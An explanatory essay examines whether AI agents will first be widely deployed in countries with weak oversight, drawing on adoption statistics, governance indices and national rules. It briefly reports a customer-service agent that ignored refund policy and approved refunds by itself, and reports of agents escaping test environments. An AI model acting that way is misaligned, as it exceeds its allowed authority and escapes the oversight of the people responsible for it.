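# Will autonomous AI agents first reach mass deployment in countries with weak oversight capacity?

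## What exactly is the question, and what would count as an answer?

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and move money. Countries differ in how quickly they adopt agents and how well they can supervise them, and those that adopt quickly may not supervise well. The question is whether agents will reach mass deployment first in countries that are poorly equipped to notice and stop failures. The answer depends on how several terms in that question are defined.

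### What an agent does with a refund

No definition of an agent is generally accepted, as Mohanty (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents as systems that sense and change their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools where a goal requires them. This definition is close to the wording above.

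*LifeMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, includes an example from *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve the simulated customers of an online shop. A customer, Omar Anderson, gives a name and postcode and wants to return an electric kettle and a wall clock, with the refund going to a credit card. The agent uses the name and postcode to find the account number in the shop's database, then opens the order. It calls the shop's return function with the order number and the codes for the two items and the card, and tells Anderson that it has requested the return. In a real shop, the payment system would then send the refund.

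A chatbot could explain the return policy to Anderson and draft a reply. An employee would still have to check who Anderson is, find the order, decide whether the policy covers the two items, enter the return and release the money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* likewise excludes simple chatbots from its definition of agents because they do not control the workflow.

The line between describing and acting matters because an agent can act on its own mistakes. JOST's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after the flight, and a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable. The chatbot had only described a policy, but an agent with the same error in its instructions could have paid the claim, and every similar claim, until somebody looked at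 the accounts. Something like this has reportedly happened. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

Shops can build checks into their agents. *τ-bench* requires its retail agent to list the details of any return and get the customer's explicit confirmation before acting, and to transfer the customer to a human if it isn't allowed to handle a request. (*LifeMem*'s printed version of the Anderson exchange shows no such confirmation, but it may be abridged.) OpenAI advises developers to have a person oversee large refunds until confidence in the agent grows.

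*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 simulated business tasks and passed a task only if every check on it succeeded. The systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Customer support was the hardest of the nine fields, with an average completion rate of 56%. In 650 runs the reply to the customer was fine but the run failed another check, for instance on the action the agent took or the records it changed, so a supervisor who read only the conversations would have missed all 650 failures.

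Companies already offer such agents in commercial products. Amazon's cloud business added refund-processing agents to its customer-service product on 30 November 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

### How autonomous, and how widespread

Autonomy is a matter of degree. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. Two shops could run identical software, for example, with one having an employee approve every refund and the other letting the agent pay refunds alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation allows its agents to do on a five-level scale, and predicts that most real applications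 will stay on the lower three levels. An agent therefore counts as autonomous here if it carries out the steps of a task itself, even if a person approves the large payments, because a stricter test would exclude nearly everything now in use.

Mass deployment means that a large share of a country's firms, workers or public services routinely use agents. A pilot in one bank or a product launch does not qualify. It also requires users to delegate tasks to the agents, rather than get help from AI while doing the tasks themselves. Many statistics don't separate the two. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that user surveys often fail to distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots. If 40% of a country's firms say they "use AI", agents could therefore be in mass deployment there or hardly used at all.

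### Three meanings of "first"

"First" can mean the earliest date, the highest share of firms or workers using agents, or the most use relative to a country's ability to supervise it. A different country could come first on each measure. Suppose mass deployment begins when a fifth of a country's firms use agents routinely. This threshold is arbitrary, and the countries and figures below are invented.

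| | Northland | Midland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Date of passing one fifth | March 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| Share using agents, end of 2028 | 30% | 45% | 22% |
| Firms using agents, end of 2028 | 300,000 | 90,000 | 88,000 |
| Trained supervisors | 600 | 300 | 20 |
| Agent-using firms per supervisor | 500 | 300 | 4,400 |

Northland ranks first by date, and Midland ranks first by share. Southland ranks last on both measures, but each of its supervisors has 4,400 firms to watch, almost nine times as many as a supervisor in Northland.

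The supervision ratio can be high even where few firms use agents. If only 5% of Southland's firms used them, that would be 20,000 firms, or 1,000 per supervisor, which is still twice Northland's figure. A country with no supervisors would have the highest ratio of all even if only one firm used agents. A high ratio is therefore relevant to the question only if the country has also passed the threshold for mass deployment. Headcount is also a crude measure of capacity, and the ratio counts a firm whose agent refunds ten dollars the same as a firm whose agent approves mortgages.

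The question is literally about when each country reaches mass deployment, but the worry behind it is mostly about supervision. Northland, the well-supervised country, went first, so the literal answer is "no", even though Southland's oversight of its agents would still be weak.

### What supervision takes

Oversight capacity is the practical ability to learn what AI systems are doing, judge it and compel changes. For example, a shop's refund agent might start turning down customers whose names it fails to match with their orders. To correct this, a government needs a rule that the shop is breaking, such as a consumer law. It also needs access to the agent's records, someone with the expertise to recognise the pattern in them, and the power to make the shop fix the agent or switch it off. In practice, that power requires money, staff and courts that reach decisions in reasonable time. Rules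 therefore add to oversight capacity only as far as someone can apply them.

Oversight capacity includes access to information, which is easy to overlook. Mohanty argues that a regulator has to see what an agent did, in what order and with which tools, before it can work out who is responsible. That record often belongs to a company abroad. An opinion piece, CircleID's *Africa's AI Governance Crisis Is Not a Regulatory Gap*, describes a minister in Dakar who asks who can see citizens' data inside an AI system. Often the minister is only referred to the provider's terms of service, and expertise would not help much with that.

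A country can have strict rules and little capacity to enforce them, because a government can copy a law far faster than it can train inspectors. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that Bangladesh has proposed seven regulatory bodies for AI and an oversight committee with near-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants there, expect the planned data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning. Rich countries have a milder form of the same problem. Only eight of the European Union's 27 members had formally designated enforcement bodies by the EU's deadline of August 2025.

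A government can also have expertise and information without an AI act. Britain has no general AI statute, but *Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) puts the money earmarked for its AI Safety Institute at €116 million, against €46.5 million for the EU's new AI Office, which has an act to enforce. Stein's study formed part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, who wanted to track the tools that let agents make payments. Expertise and information don't amount to enforcement power, though, and a government that can see a problem but has no legal means to act on it has only part of the capacity it needs for oversight.

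High oversight capacity, as defined above, does not imply that oversight is independent or that the government is accountable. A state may have excellent engineers and the authority to pull any company's records within a day, but no court that would rule against a ministry, no newspaper free to print what went wrong and no auditor protected from dismissal by the government. Such a state can deal with a refund agent that overpays, but it will do a poor job of judging an agent run by its own police or tax office, because the deployer and the supervisor answer to the same people. It can also repair failures quietly, so that nobody abroad learns from them.

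### Whose country counts

An agent's developer, its deployer and the people it affects may all be in different countries. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or agent, and the deployer is the firm or public body that uses it. The people affected may have no dealings with either. Suppose a call-centre company in Manila uses a Californian developer's agent to handle returns for shoppers in Germany, who are waiting for refunds. Philippine officials can visit the company's office, but the shoppers are in another country. German officials receive the complaints, while the records are in Manila or on servers in California. American officials can reach the developer, which may know very little about the returns.

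Developers told Mohanty in interviews that their contracts restrict them from watching what happens inside a customer's systems, so responsibility should sit closest to where the agent acts. Deployers reply that developers design the safeguards and decide how anyone can use the agent. If the Manila company runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public, so anyone can run it on their own machines), the developer cannot see anything the agent does.

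Hacker and colleagues are fairly hopeful about oversight by the deployer's country. They distinguish "developer states", mainly the United States and China, from "deployer states", which host businesses that adapt existing models. They argue that a deployer state can punish a local firm without foreign help, and that it faces many small companies instead of a few giants that can outbid it for talent and hide what they know. Their argument depends largely on the market staying that way. It reasonably describes a local software house building its own application, but it fits less well when a shop subscribes to a ready-made refund agent from Amazon, because most of the knowledge about the agent is then held outside the country.

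A deployment counts toward the country where the deployer puts the agent to work. This is the natural choice for a question about firms, workers and public services, but it doesn't capture harm in other countries. In the Manila example, the Philippine figure goes up while the people at risk live in Germany. The place of harm therefore needs separate attention when it differs from the place of deployment.

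### Two hunches and how to test them

People tend to approach this question with one of two hunches. One is that lax oversight attracts risky technology. A company that faces audits and lawsuits at home has a reason to try an agent that might misfire in a place where nobody audits. Choosing a location for its lighter rules or enforcement is called regulatory arbitrage. Governments that want the investment may loosen their rules to get it, and their neighbours may follow. Governments can also deploy technology recklessly themselves. Chowdhury and Das report that Indonesia rolled out facial recognition for its police without any legal framework, in the same year that its national data centre suffered a major breach. That case shows a state deploying technology before it has rules for it, but not a company moving abroad to escape stricter rules, and the hunch needs evidence of both.

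The other hunch is that rich places adopt everything first. Agents need fast connections, digital records to work on and staff who can install them, and an hour of saved labour is worth more where wages are high. Early figures give this some support. Stein estimates that about half of all use of agent tools is in the United States. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use of any kind of AI above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

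Both hunches can be true if rich countries adopt agents first while poorer ones end up with more use than they can supervise. They conflict only about what causes early adoption, and a ranking of countries is weak evidence about that. Chowdhury and Das cite an index of 40 countries in which high-income states lead middle-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in the ability to implement AI rules. Income and oversight are so closely linked that a poor country's late start may reflect its poverty and have nothing to do with its regulators. It is fairer to compare countries with similar incomes and infrastructure but different oversight. If the weakly supervised ones pass the threshold sooner, lax oversight does attract agents. If they pass it at the same time or later, it does not, and the remaining danger is in countries like Southland, which adopt late but still have far more agents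 than they can supervise.

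## Where are AI agents used most today?

Nobody seems to publish figures on how many firms in each country routinely use AI agents, but three sources measure something related. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code on request. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts conversations with Claude, a chatbot from the American developer Anthropic. Stein counted downloads of the tools that agents use to take actions. Rich countries lead in all three, though not always the same ones, and the sources that measure agent use more directly have less reliable figures for each country.

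### People who use any kind of AI

Microsoft uses telemetry, the anonymous usage records that its products send back, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population size. The adjustments matter most where Microsoft has the fewest customers. In a country where most people go online by phone, for example, Windows users are a small and probably richer part of the population.

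By this measure, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranks 21st. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). A second-quarter edition covering 147 economies came out on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The last column combines two press accounts of that edition, a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9 and *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) from China's 凤凰网.

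| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
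| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. The proportional gap has hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups. People in the North are still a little under 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

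Roughly two thirds of all users live in the South, even though the rate of use is lower there, because the South has about four fifths of the world's working-age people. Their number could matter a good deal if software updates turn chatbots into agents. Stein notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both added a ready-made Google Calendar tool to their chatbots in 2025. A person can therefore end up with something like an agent without having chosen one.

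Internet access explains part of the gap. Microsoft puts it at 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South. Dividing the share of people who used generative AI in the first quarter by the share with internet access gives a usage rate among people online of about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft already uses internet access to build its estimates, but it is consistent with the hunch that infrastructure determines how fast adoption spreads.

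Income and infrastructure don't explain all the differences between countries. Late in 2025, Jordan (27.0%) and Costa Rica (26.5%) were within two points of the United States. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, IT-Online reported, while Thailand, whose income per head is broadly similar, was at 12.4%. Language may be part of the reason. Microsoft credits South Korea's jump partly to models' improved Korean, along with government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits. On a benchmark built from the country's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 and GPT-5 scored 100. Influences like these could easily make the effect of strict regulation hard to detect.

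AI use can't be compared between countries in much of Africa. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. If one of these countries has a capable regulator and another doesn't, their identical values are not evidence that oversight has no effect on AI use.

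The larger problem is that these figures don't separate agent use from chatbot use, so a person who asked for one recipe in three months counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Microsoft does have one series on agents, from its code-sharing site GitHub. Pull requests (proposals to change a shared program) involving agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, but the series is global and doesn't show where agents are used. The closest national figure covers all code uploads, including code that people wrote themselves. Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes than a year earlier, compared with a 78% rise worldwide.

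### How much Claude's users hand over

Appel and colleagues took a random sample of a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude and sorted them by country. To allow for population they devised a usage index:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country scores 1 if its share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population in the data. The United States scores 3.62 because it had 21.6% of use and about 6% of that population. India had the second-largest share of use, 7.2%, but scores only 0.27 because its population is so large. Israel has the highest score, 7.00, followed by Singapore with 4.57. Indonesia scores 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2.

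Claude use per person tends to be higher in richer countries, by about 0.7% for each 1% of additional income per working-age person. A country with twice the income of another therefore tends to have roughly 60% more use per person. Kuwait is one exception, a rich country in the same bottom tier of the index as Ghana and Rwanda.

Claude's users do not represent all of a country's AI users, however. France is well ahead of the United States in Microsoft's estimates, but its Claude index of 1.94 is only about half the American one, presumably because the French use other chatbots. A low Claude index could therefore mean that people in a country rarely use AI, or only that they rarely use Claude.

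The more unusual finding is that countries with a low usage index had more automation. Appel and colleagues classified each conversation with Claude as automation if the user handed over a task and either took the result or just sent back corrections. They classified it as augmentation if the user asked for explanations, worked through a task jointly with Claude or wanted feedback on their own work.

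Automation may be more common in countries with lower usage simply because people there use Claude for different tasks. Coding makes up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, and people may be more willing to delegate fixing a web page than their own studies. The researchers therefore ran a partial regression, which removes the variation predicted by task mix from both automation share and the usage index, then compares what is left. The relationship remained, with a slope of −3.1. Taken at face value, this means each additional point on the index is associated with about three percentage points less automation, so a country at India's level would automate about ten points more than one at the American level even if both asked Claude for the same kinds of work. Usage accounts for about 39% of the variation in automation between countries that task mix leaves unexplained.

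Nobody has established why users delegate more to AI in some countries than in others. Appel and colleagues suggest culture, economic conditions, or a tendency for the earliest users in any country to delegate more. The worldwide share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025, while Claude was gaining new kinds of users. If early users were the whole explanation, that share should have fallen as AI spread, though better models may have outweighed the decline. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that delegation will decline by itself.

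Someone who works through a budget with Claude step by step sees each version and has several chances to notice a wrong total. Someone who asks for a finished budget has one chance, after Claude delivers it, and might not take it. It is reasonable to guess that users in low-adoption countries check Claude's work less, but the study did not measure this. Conversation records don't show how much users check, because they may do it elsewhere. For example, a programmer can hand over an entire task and then test the result thoroughly, while a student can chat for an hour and believe every word. If the guess is right, more errors would get past users in countries where, on the whole, fewer officials are equipped to catch them later.

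Americans probably still delegate much more work per person than Indians do. They use Claude about 13 times as much per person, so even if Indians delegated work in every conversation and Americans in only a third of theirs, Americans would delegate more than four times as much per person.

All of these conversations took place in a chat window, where Claude mostly produces text that a person then uses. Businesses that deploy agents are more likely to connect Claude to their own software through its API. Automation made up 77% of API use, compared with about half of use in the chat window, but Appel and colleagues released no API figures by country.

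### Downloads of agent tools

Stein's study comes closest to measuring agent use. Most large developers let their agents reach outside software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To let agents use a calendar or a payment account, a programmer writes a small program called an MCP server, which gives agents a set of tools. Many programmers publish these servers, so outsiders can count them.

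Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers that nobody had starred on GitHub, then used a Claude model to remove entries that were documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

The model also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. In the kettle example, looking up Omar Anderson's order takes a perception tool and requesting the return takes an action tool. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

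Stein estimated use from monthly downloads of 3,854 of the servers on NPM and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The share rose more among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million a month thirteen months later. Servers that can make payments are a small part of this, but their number grew from 47 to 1,578 over the same period.

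Downloads don't measure how often agents use a tool, though. A payment tool that a developer tries twice counts the same as one that a shop installs once and uses to pay ten thousand refunds. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool in the bundle, so an agent that only reads web pages through a browser server still adds to the action share. About 90% of the downloads are of servers for software development and other IT work, and Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The study probably misses Amazon's ready-made refund agents because it leaves out tools that run on a provider's own computers.

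The country figures come from a much smaller dataset, PyPI downloads of 528 servers with action tools up to October 2025. Downloads were located by the internet address of the machine that made them. About half went to the United States, although the paper's conclusion gives the share as 57%. Western Europe had about 20%, China and Singapore about 5% each, and South Korea 2.3%. No other country reached 2%, including India, which ranked second in the world in conversations with Claude.

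Internet addresses show where a computer is, which may not be where the agent's deployer is. Singapore's share matches China's despite its far smaller population, probably partly because Singapore hosts data centres for much of Asia. The call-centre company in Manila would count as American if it ran its agents on rented computers in Virginia. Counting by address probably overstates the American share and understates the shares of countries with few data centres, though nobody has measured by how much.

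Stein also compares the downloads with figures from other studies. The table below includes OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

| | Share of world's workers | Claude chats, November 2025 | OpenRouter traffic, May–November 2025 | Agent-tool downloads, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.8% | 26.0% | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| Europe | 6.7% | 20.5% | 21.3% | 18.4% |
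| China | 20.9% | not available | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Rest of the world | 67.7% | 53.4% | 25.5% | 20.8% |

(China's share of downloads is 11% here and 5% above because the table includes tools that only read or analyse.)

The United States' share of Claude chats is about five times its share of the world's workers, and its share of tool downloads is about ten times. The rest of the world has more than half of the chats but only a fifth of the downloads. So the lead of rich countries, and of the United States in particular, seems to be larger for agents than for chatbots. We would expect the opposite if agents were already concentrated in countries with weak oversight. This also makes Microsoft's ranking, in which the United States is 21st, a poor guide to where agents are used.

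OpenRouter and the download registries both serve programmers, mostly Western ones, so the two right-hand columns may reflect where programmers work more than where firms use agents. Most of OpenRouter's traffic doesn't come from agents either, since only about 15% of it involved calls to tools by late 2025. The argument gets some support from research Stein cites on Comet, a product with a broader public. Comet is a browser from the American company Perplexity with an agent that can book flights, and the research found more use of it in countries with higher income per head.

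National totals can also hide small pockets of risky use. One server in Stein's data lets agents place trades through MetaTrader, a platform popular with currency traders. More than 80% of the server's downloads came from Cyprus, which is too small to show up in the overall breakdown by country. This may be because many online brokers are based there, and a few machines that reinstall the tool automatically could also produce the same figure. But financial trading is among the highest-stakes work that the study found agents equipped to do.

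### China, and places where American products are scarce

China is the biggest gap in the evidence. Claude and ChatGPT are not available there, and Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of the country, as it is in Russia and Iran, according to Our World in Data. Chinese programmers often install software from domestic copies of PyPI, and Stein's count excludes downloads from private copies, so the 5% is better read as a minimum. Chinese firms could be deploying agents on a larger scale than American ones without any of the three sources showing it.

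The available data may also miss agent use in poorer countries that rely on Chinese models. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free chatbot and open-weight models, had 89% of the market in China in late 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions, and cites promotion by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei as one reason. These figures are for a chatbot, so they are not evidence that African firms run agents on DeepSeek's models. But if a bank in Nairobi ran such agents on its own servers, with tools it had written itself, this would add almost nothing to Microsoft's estimates and nothing to Anthropic's or Stein's.

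## Which governments can supervise AI agents today?

The United States accounts for the largest share of agent use in the available figures, so its government's ability to supervise agents matters a lot. No index seems to measure that ability directly for any country. The nearest substitutes are three broader indices from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the British consultancy Oxford Insights. One of them rates AI governance slightly higher in Rwanda than in Singapore, which suggests that it measures something other than practical capacity to supervise agents. More practical tests are who may inspect an agent, how many specialists the state employs, whether they can test models, and whether officials have ever made a company change something.

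### What the indices count

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains how the World Bank combines 35 surveys and sets of expert ratings into six indicators. The closest to oversight capacity is government effectiveness, which covers perceptions of public services, the civil service and how a government carries out its policies. Regulatory quality is a less suitable measure, despite its name, because it covers rules that promote private sector development. A government that inspected every shop's AI refund agent could score lower on it if businesses found the inspections burdensome.

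The Bank's statisticians treat each source as an imprecise reading of the same hidden quantity, and give more weight to sources with smaller errors. If σ²(k) is the error variance of source k, the uncertainty in a country's score is:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(1 + the sum of 1/σ²(k) over the country's sources)

Two sources with an error variance of 0.5 each would give a standard error of about 0.45, and eight such sources would give about 0.24. Scores run from roughly −2.5 to 2.5, and with errors of this size, a gap of a few tenths between two countries is often too small to be meaningful. In 2024, between 55% and 69% of country pairs differed by a statistically significant amount, depending on the indicator.

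Perceptions have an advantage here because businesses know whether inspectors actually visit, whatever the statute says. But the indicators cover government in general, and when a source skips a year, the Bank reuses its last figures. A country could hire fifty AI inspectors and its score might not change for years.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how ready 174 countries were to adopt AI as of 2023. It rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1, averages the indicators into four dimensions (digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, and regulation and ethics), and then averages the four into an overall score. The indicators include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. The regulation dimension is based on perceptions of how well the law adapts to digital business and how effective and accountable the government is, and none of its indicators concerns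 inspecting or testing AI.

Regulation also makes up only a quarter of a country's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. A country with 0.9 on the other three dimensions and 0.3 on regulation would average 0.75, just behind the United States at 0.77. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* gives the US score, along with 0.80 for Singapore, 0.49 for India and 0.38 for Bangladesh. It also reports that India ranks 72nd, although the IMF advises against using the index for rankings.

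Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), is more specific to AI. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, which it groups into six "pillars". Its stated question is how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, so buying AI counts as well as supervising it. The governance pillar covers whether a government has clear principles for AI and promotes them. The resilience pillar covers how it manages the wider effects of AI, including whether it monitors new risks to safety and security. (The scores below come from the corrected edition of January 2026. The first edition, a month earlier, contained errors.)

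| | Governance pillar | Resilience pillar | World Bank government effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 78.30 | 76.42 | 2.26 |
| United States | 82.50 | 78.28 | 1.10 |
| Germany | 91.17 | 73.37 | 1.06 |
| China | 91.14 | 77.34 | 0.68 |
| India | 64.03 | 59.46 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 88.05 | 43.28 | 0.22 |
| Philippines | 83.34 | 58.17 | 0.15 |
| Brazil | 78.18 | 67.88 | −0.76 |

The last column comes from two pages on the data aggregator HistorySaid, *G20* and *ASEAN*. Both pages give the year as 2025, but the series that Jiang and colleagues describe ends in 2024, so the exact year is doubtful.

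Brazil and Singapore have almost the same score on the governance pillar, as do Nigeria (78.13) and Rwanda (78.75), but Brazil and Singapore are three points apart on a World Bank scale that spans only about five. Vietnam and the Philippines score well above Singapore on the pillar, even though the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Singapore as the regional leader in AI governance and many of its neighbours as short of technical expertise and monitoring. This is most likely because countries earn points on the pillar for publishing principles and laws. The World Bank score is probably a better guide to whether a rule will have any effect, but a country could do well on either measure without employing anyone who can read an agent's records.

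### Rules for firms that use agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes four kinds of measure. For example, a shop with a refund agent would start by limiting the agent's powers, such as by capping refunds and restricting its access to customer data. The shop would decide which actions need a person's approval. It would test the agent before launch and let it connect only to approved services. Finally, it would tell customers about the agent and train its staff.

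The ministry also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. An employee who has approved 500 correct refunds may not look closely at the next one. This bias weakens any scheme that relies on human approval, and it gets worse as agents improve.

Compliance with Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. An organisation that ignored the guidance might find it harder to persuade a court that it had been careful.

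Singapore seems to have people who follow what agents are doing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, is preparing guidelines for testing agents, and the country has an AI safety institute. The Lowy Institute reports that the authority also warned users not to give an agent called OpenClaw unrestricted access to sensitive data, and advised organisations to review their use of it in core production and financial systems. Because this was only advice, it is evidence that officials can notice and judge a problem, but not that they can compel anyone to fix it.

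India also relies on existing law. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 leave supervision mostly to sector regulators, and the government has set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a debate over whether this is enough, which grew in September after reports of agents escaping their test environments.

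Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He argues that industry bodies can agree on benchmarks but can't hold their own members to account. He adds that foreign models need testing for Indian conditions, including caste, religion and regional accents. As a testing specialist, he would presumably benefit from compulsory tests. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, replies that India overwhelmingly deploys models built by others, so a blanket law would burden start-ups without affecting the developers. He would keep rules for models voluntary but make rules for deployers binding in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

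Mangalwedhe's proposal fits Hacker and colleagues' argument for supervision by deployer states. The two men also agree more than they seem to, since both want binding rules where the stakes are high. Mangalwedhe thinks India's immediate need is the ability to test AI systems independently. Without that ability, a regulator enforcing a binding rule on credit agents would have to rely on whatever the lender chose to disclose.

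The European Union has already passed binding rules of roughly this kind. Its AI Act requires those who deploy "high-risk" systems to arrange human oversight and keep records. These systems include many that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can get credit. The duties would usually cover an agent that decides on loans but not a shop's refund agent. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

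The delay gives member states time to prepare, which many need because most missed the 2025 deadline for designating enforcement bodies. Member states' governance scores in Oxford Insights' index range from 70.64 in Croatia to 94.57 in Ireland, although the same act applies in both. The act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the developers. The EU therefore has stronger legal powers over AI than Singapore or India, but it has had few chances to show that it can use them on a deployed agent.

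### Making a company change something

Governments can confront large technology companies without an AI law, so counting only AI statutes would make countries like Nigeria and Kenya look weak. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million for taking Nigerian users' data without authorisation (Tony Blair Institute, *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*, 2025). Two months later Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion lawsuit under the country's labour laws.

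The governments in these cases had legal reach and were willing to use it, and both would carry over to agents, but expertise is scarcer. The Tony Blair Institute reports that regulators in the Global South often lack subject-matter experts, partly because skilled people emigrate. Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had AI strategies that committed to monitoring risks, but only four had a detailed method for assessing them. Kenya is the region's only member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

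India has the larger economy and its own safety institute, but its technology ministry withdrew a rule requiring companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools after the industry objected. The rule may well have been a bad one, since approving every tool would have taken far more staff than any government has. Still, the withdrawal shows that even a large state may be unable to keep a rule that companies oppose when it wants their products.

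Brazil is harder to classify. Its Senate approved an AI bill in 2024 that, like the EU's act, sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Brazil also scores 94.78 on Oxford Insights' pillar for the government's own adoption of AI and digital services, above the United States at 92.87. But its World Bank score for government effectiveness is lower than most countries'. Perhaps the people behind the World Bank's sources were thinking more of hospitals and ministries than of government apps. If both scores are right, Brazil's government could deploy agents widely in its own services but struggle to supervise agents, whether its own or others'.

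### Is the United States weak in rules, in capacity or in neither?

The classification of the country that uses agents most heavily matters more than any other country's. If its oversight counts as weak, agents are already concentrated in a country with weak oversight.

The US government's main office for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few governments get to see a model that early. But CAISI has only about $15 million for 2026, and IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to do all the administration has asked. IFP is campaigning for a bigger CAISI budget, so its estimate may be too high. IFP also estimates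 that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people and no computing power.

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The safety documents for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Transformer describes CAISI's experts as among the best in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to them.

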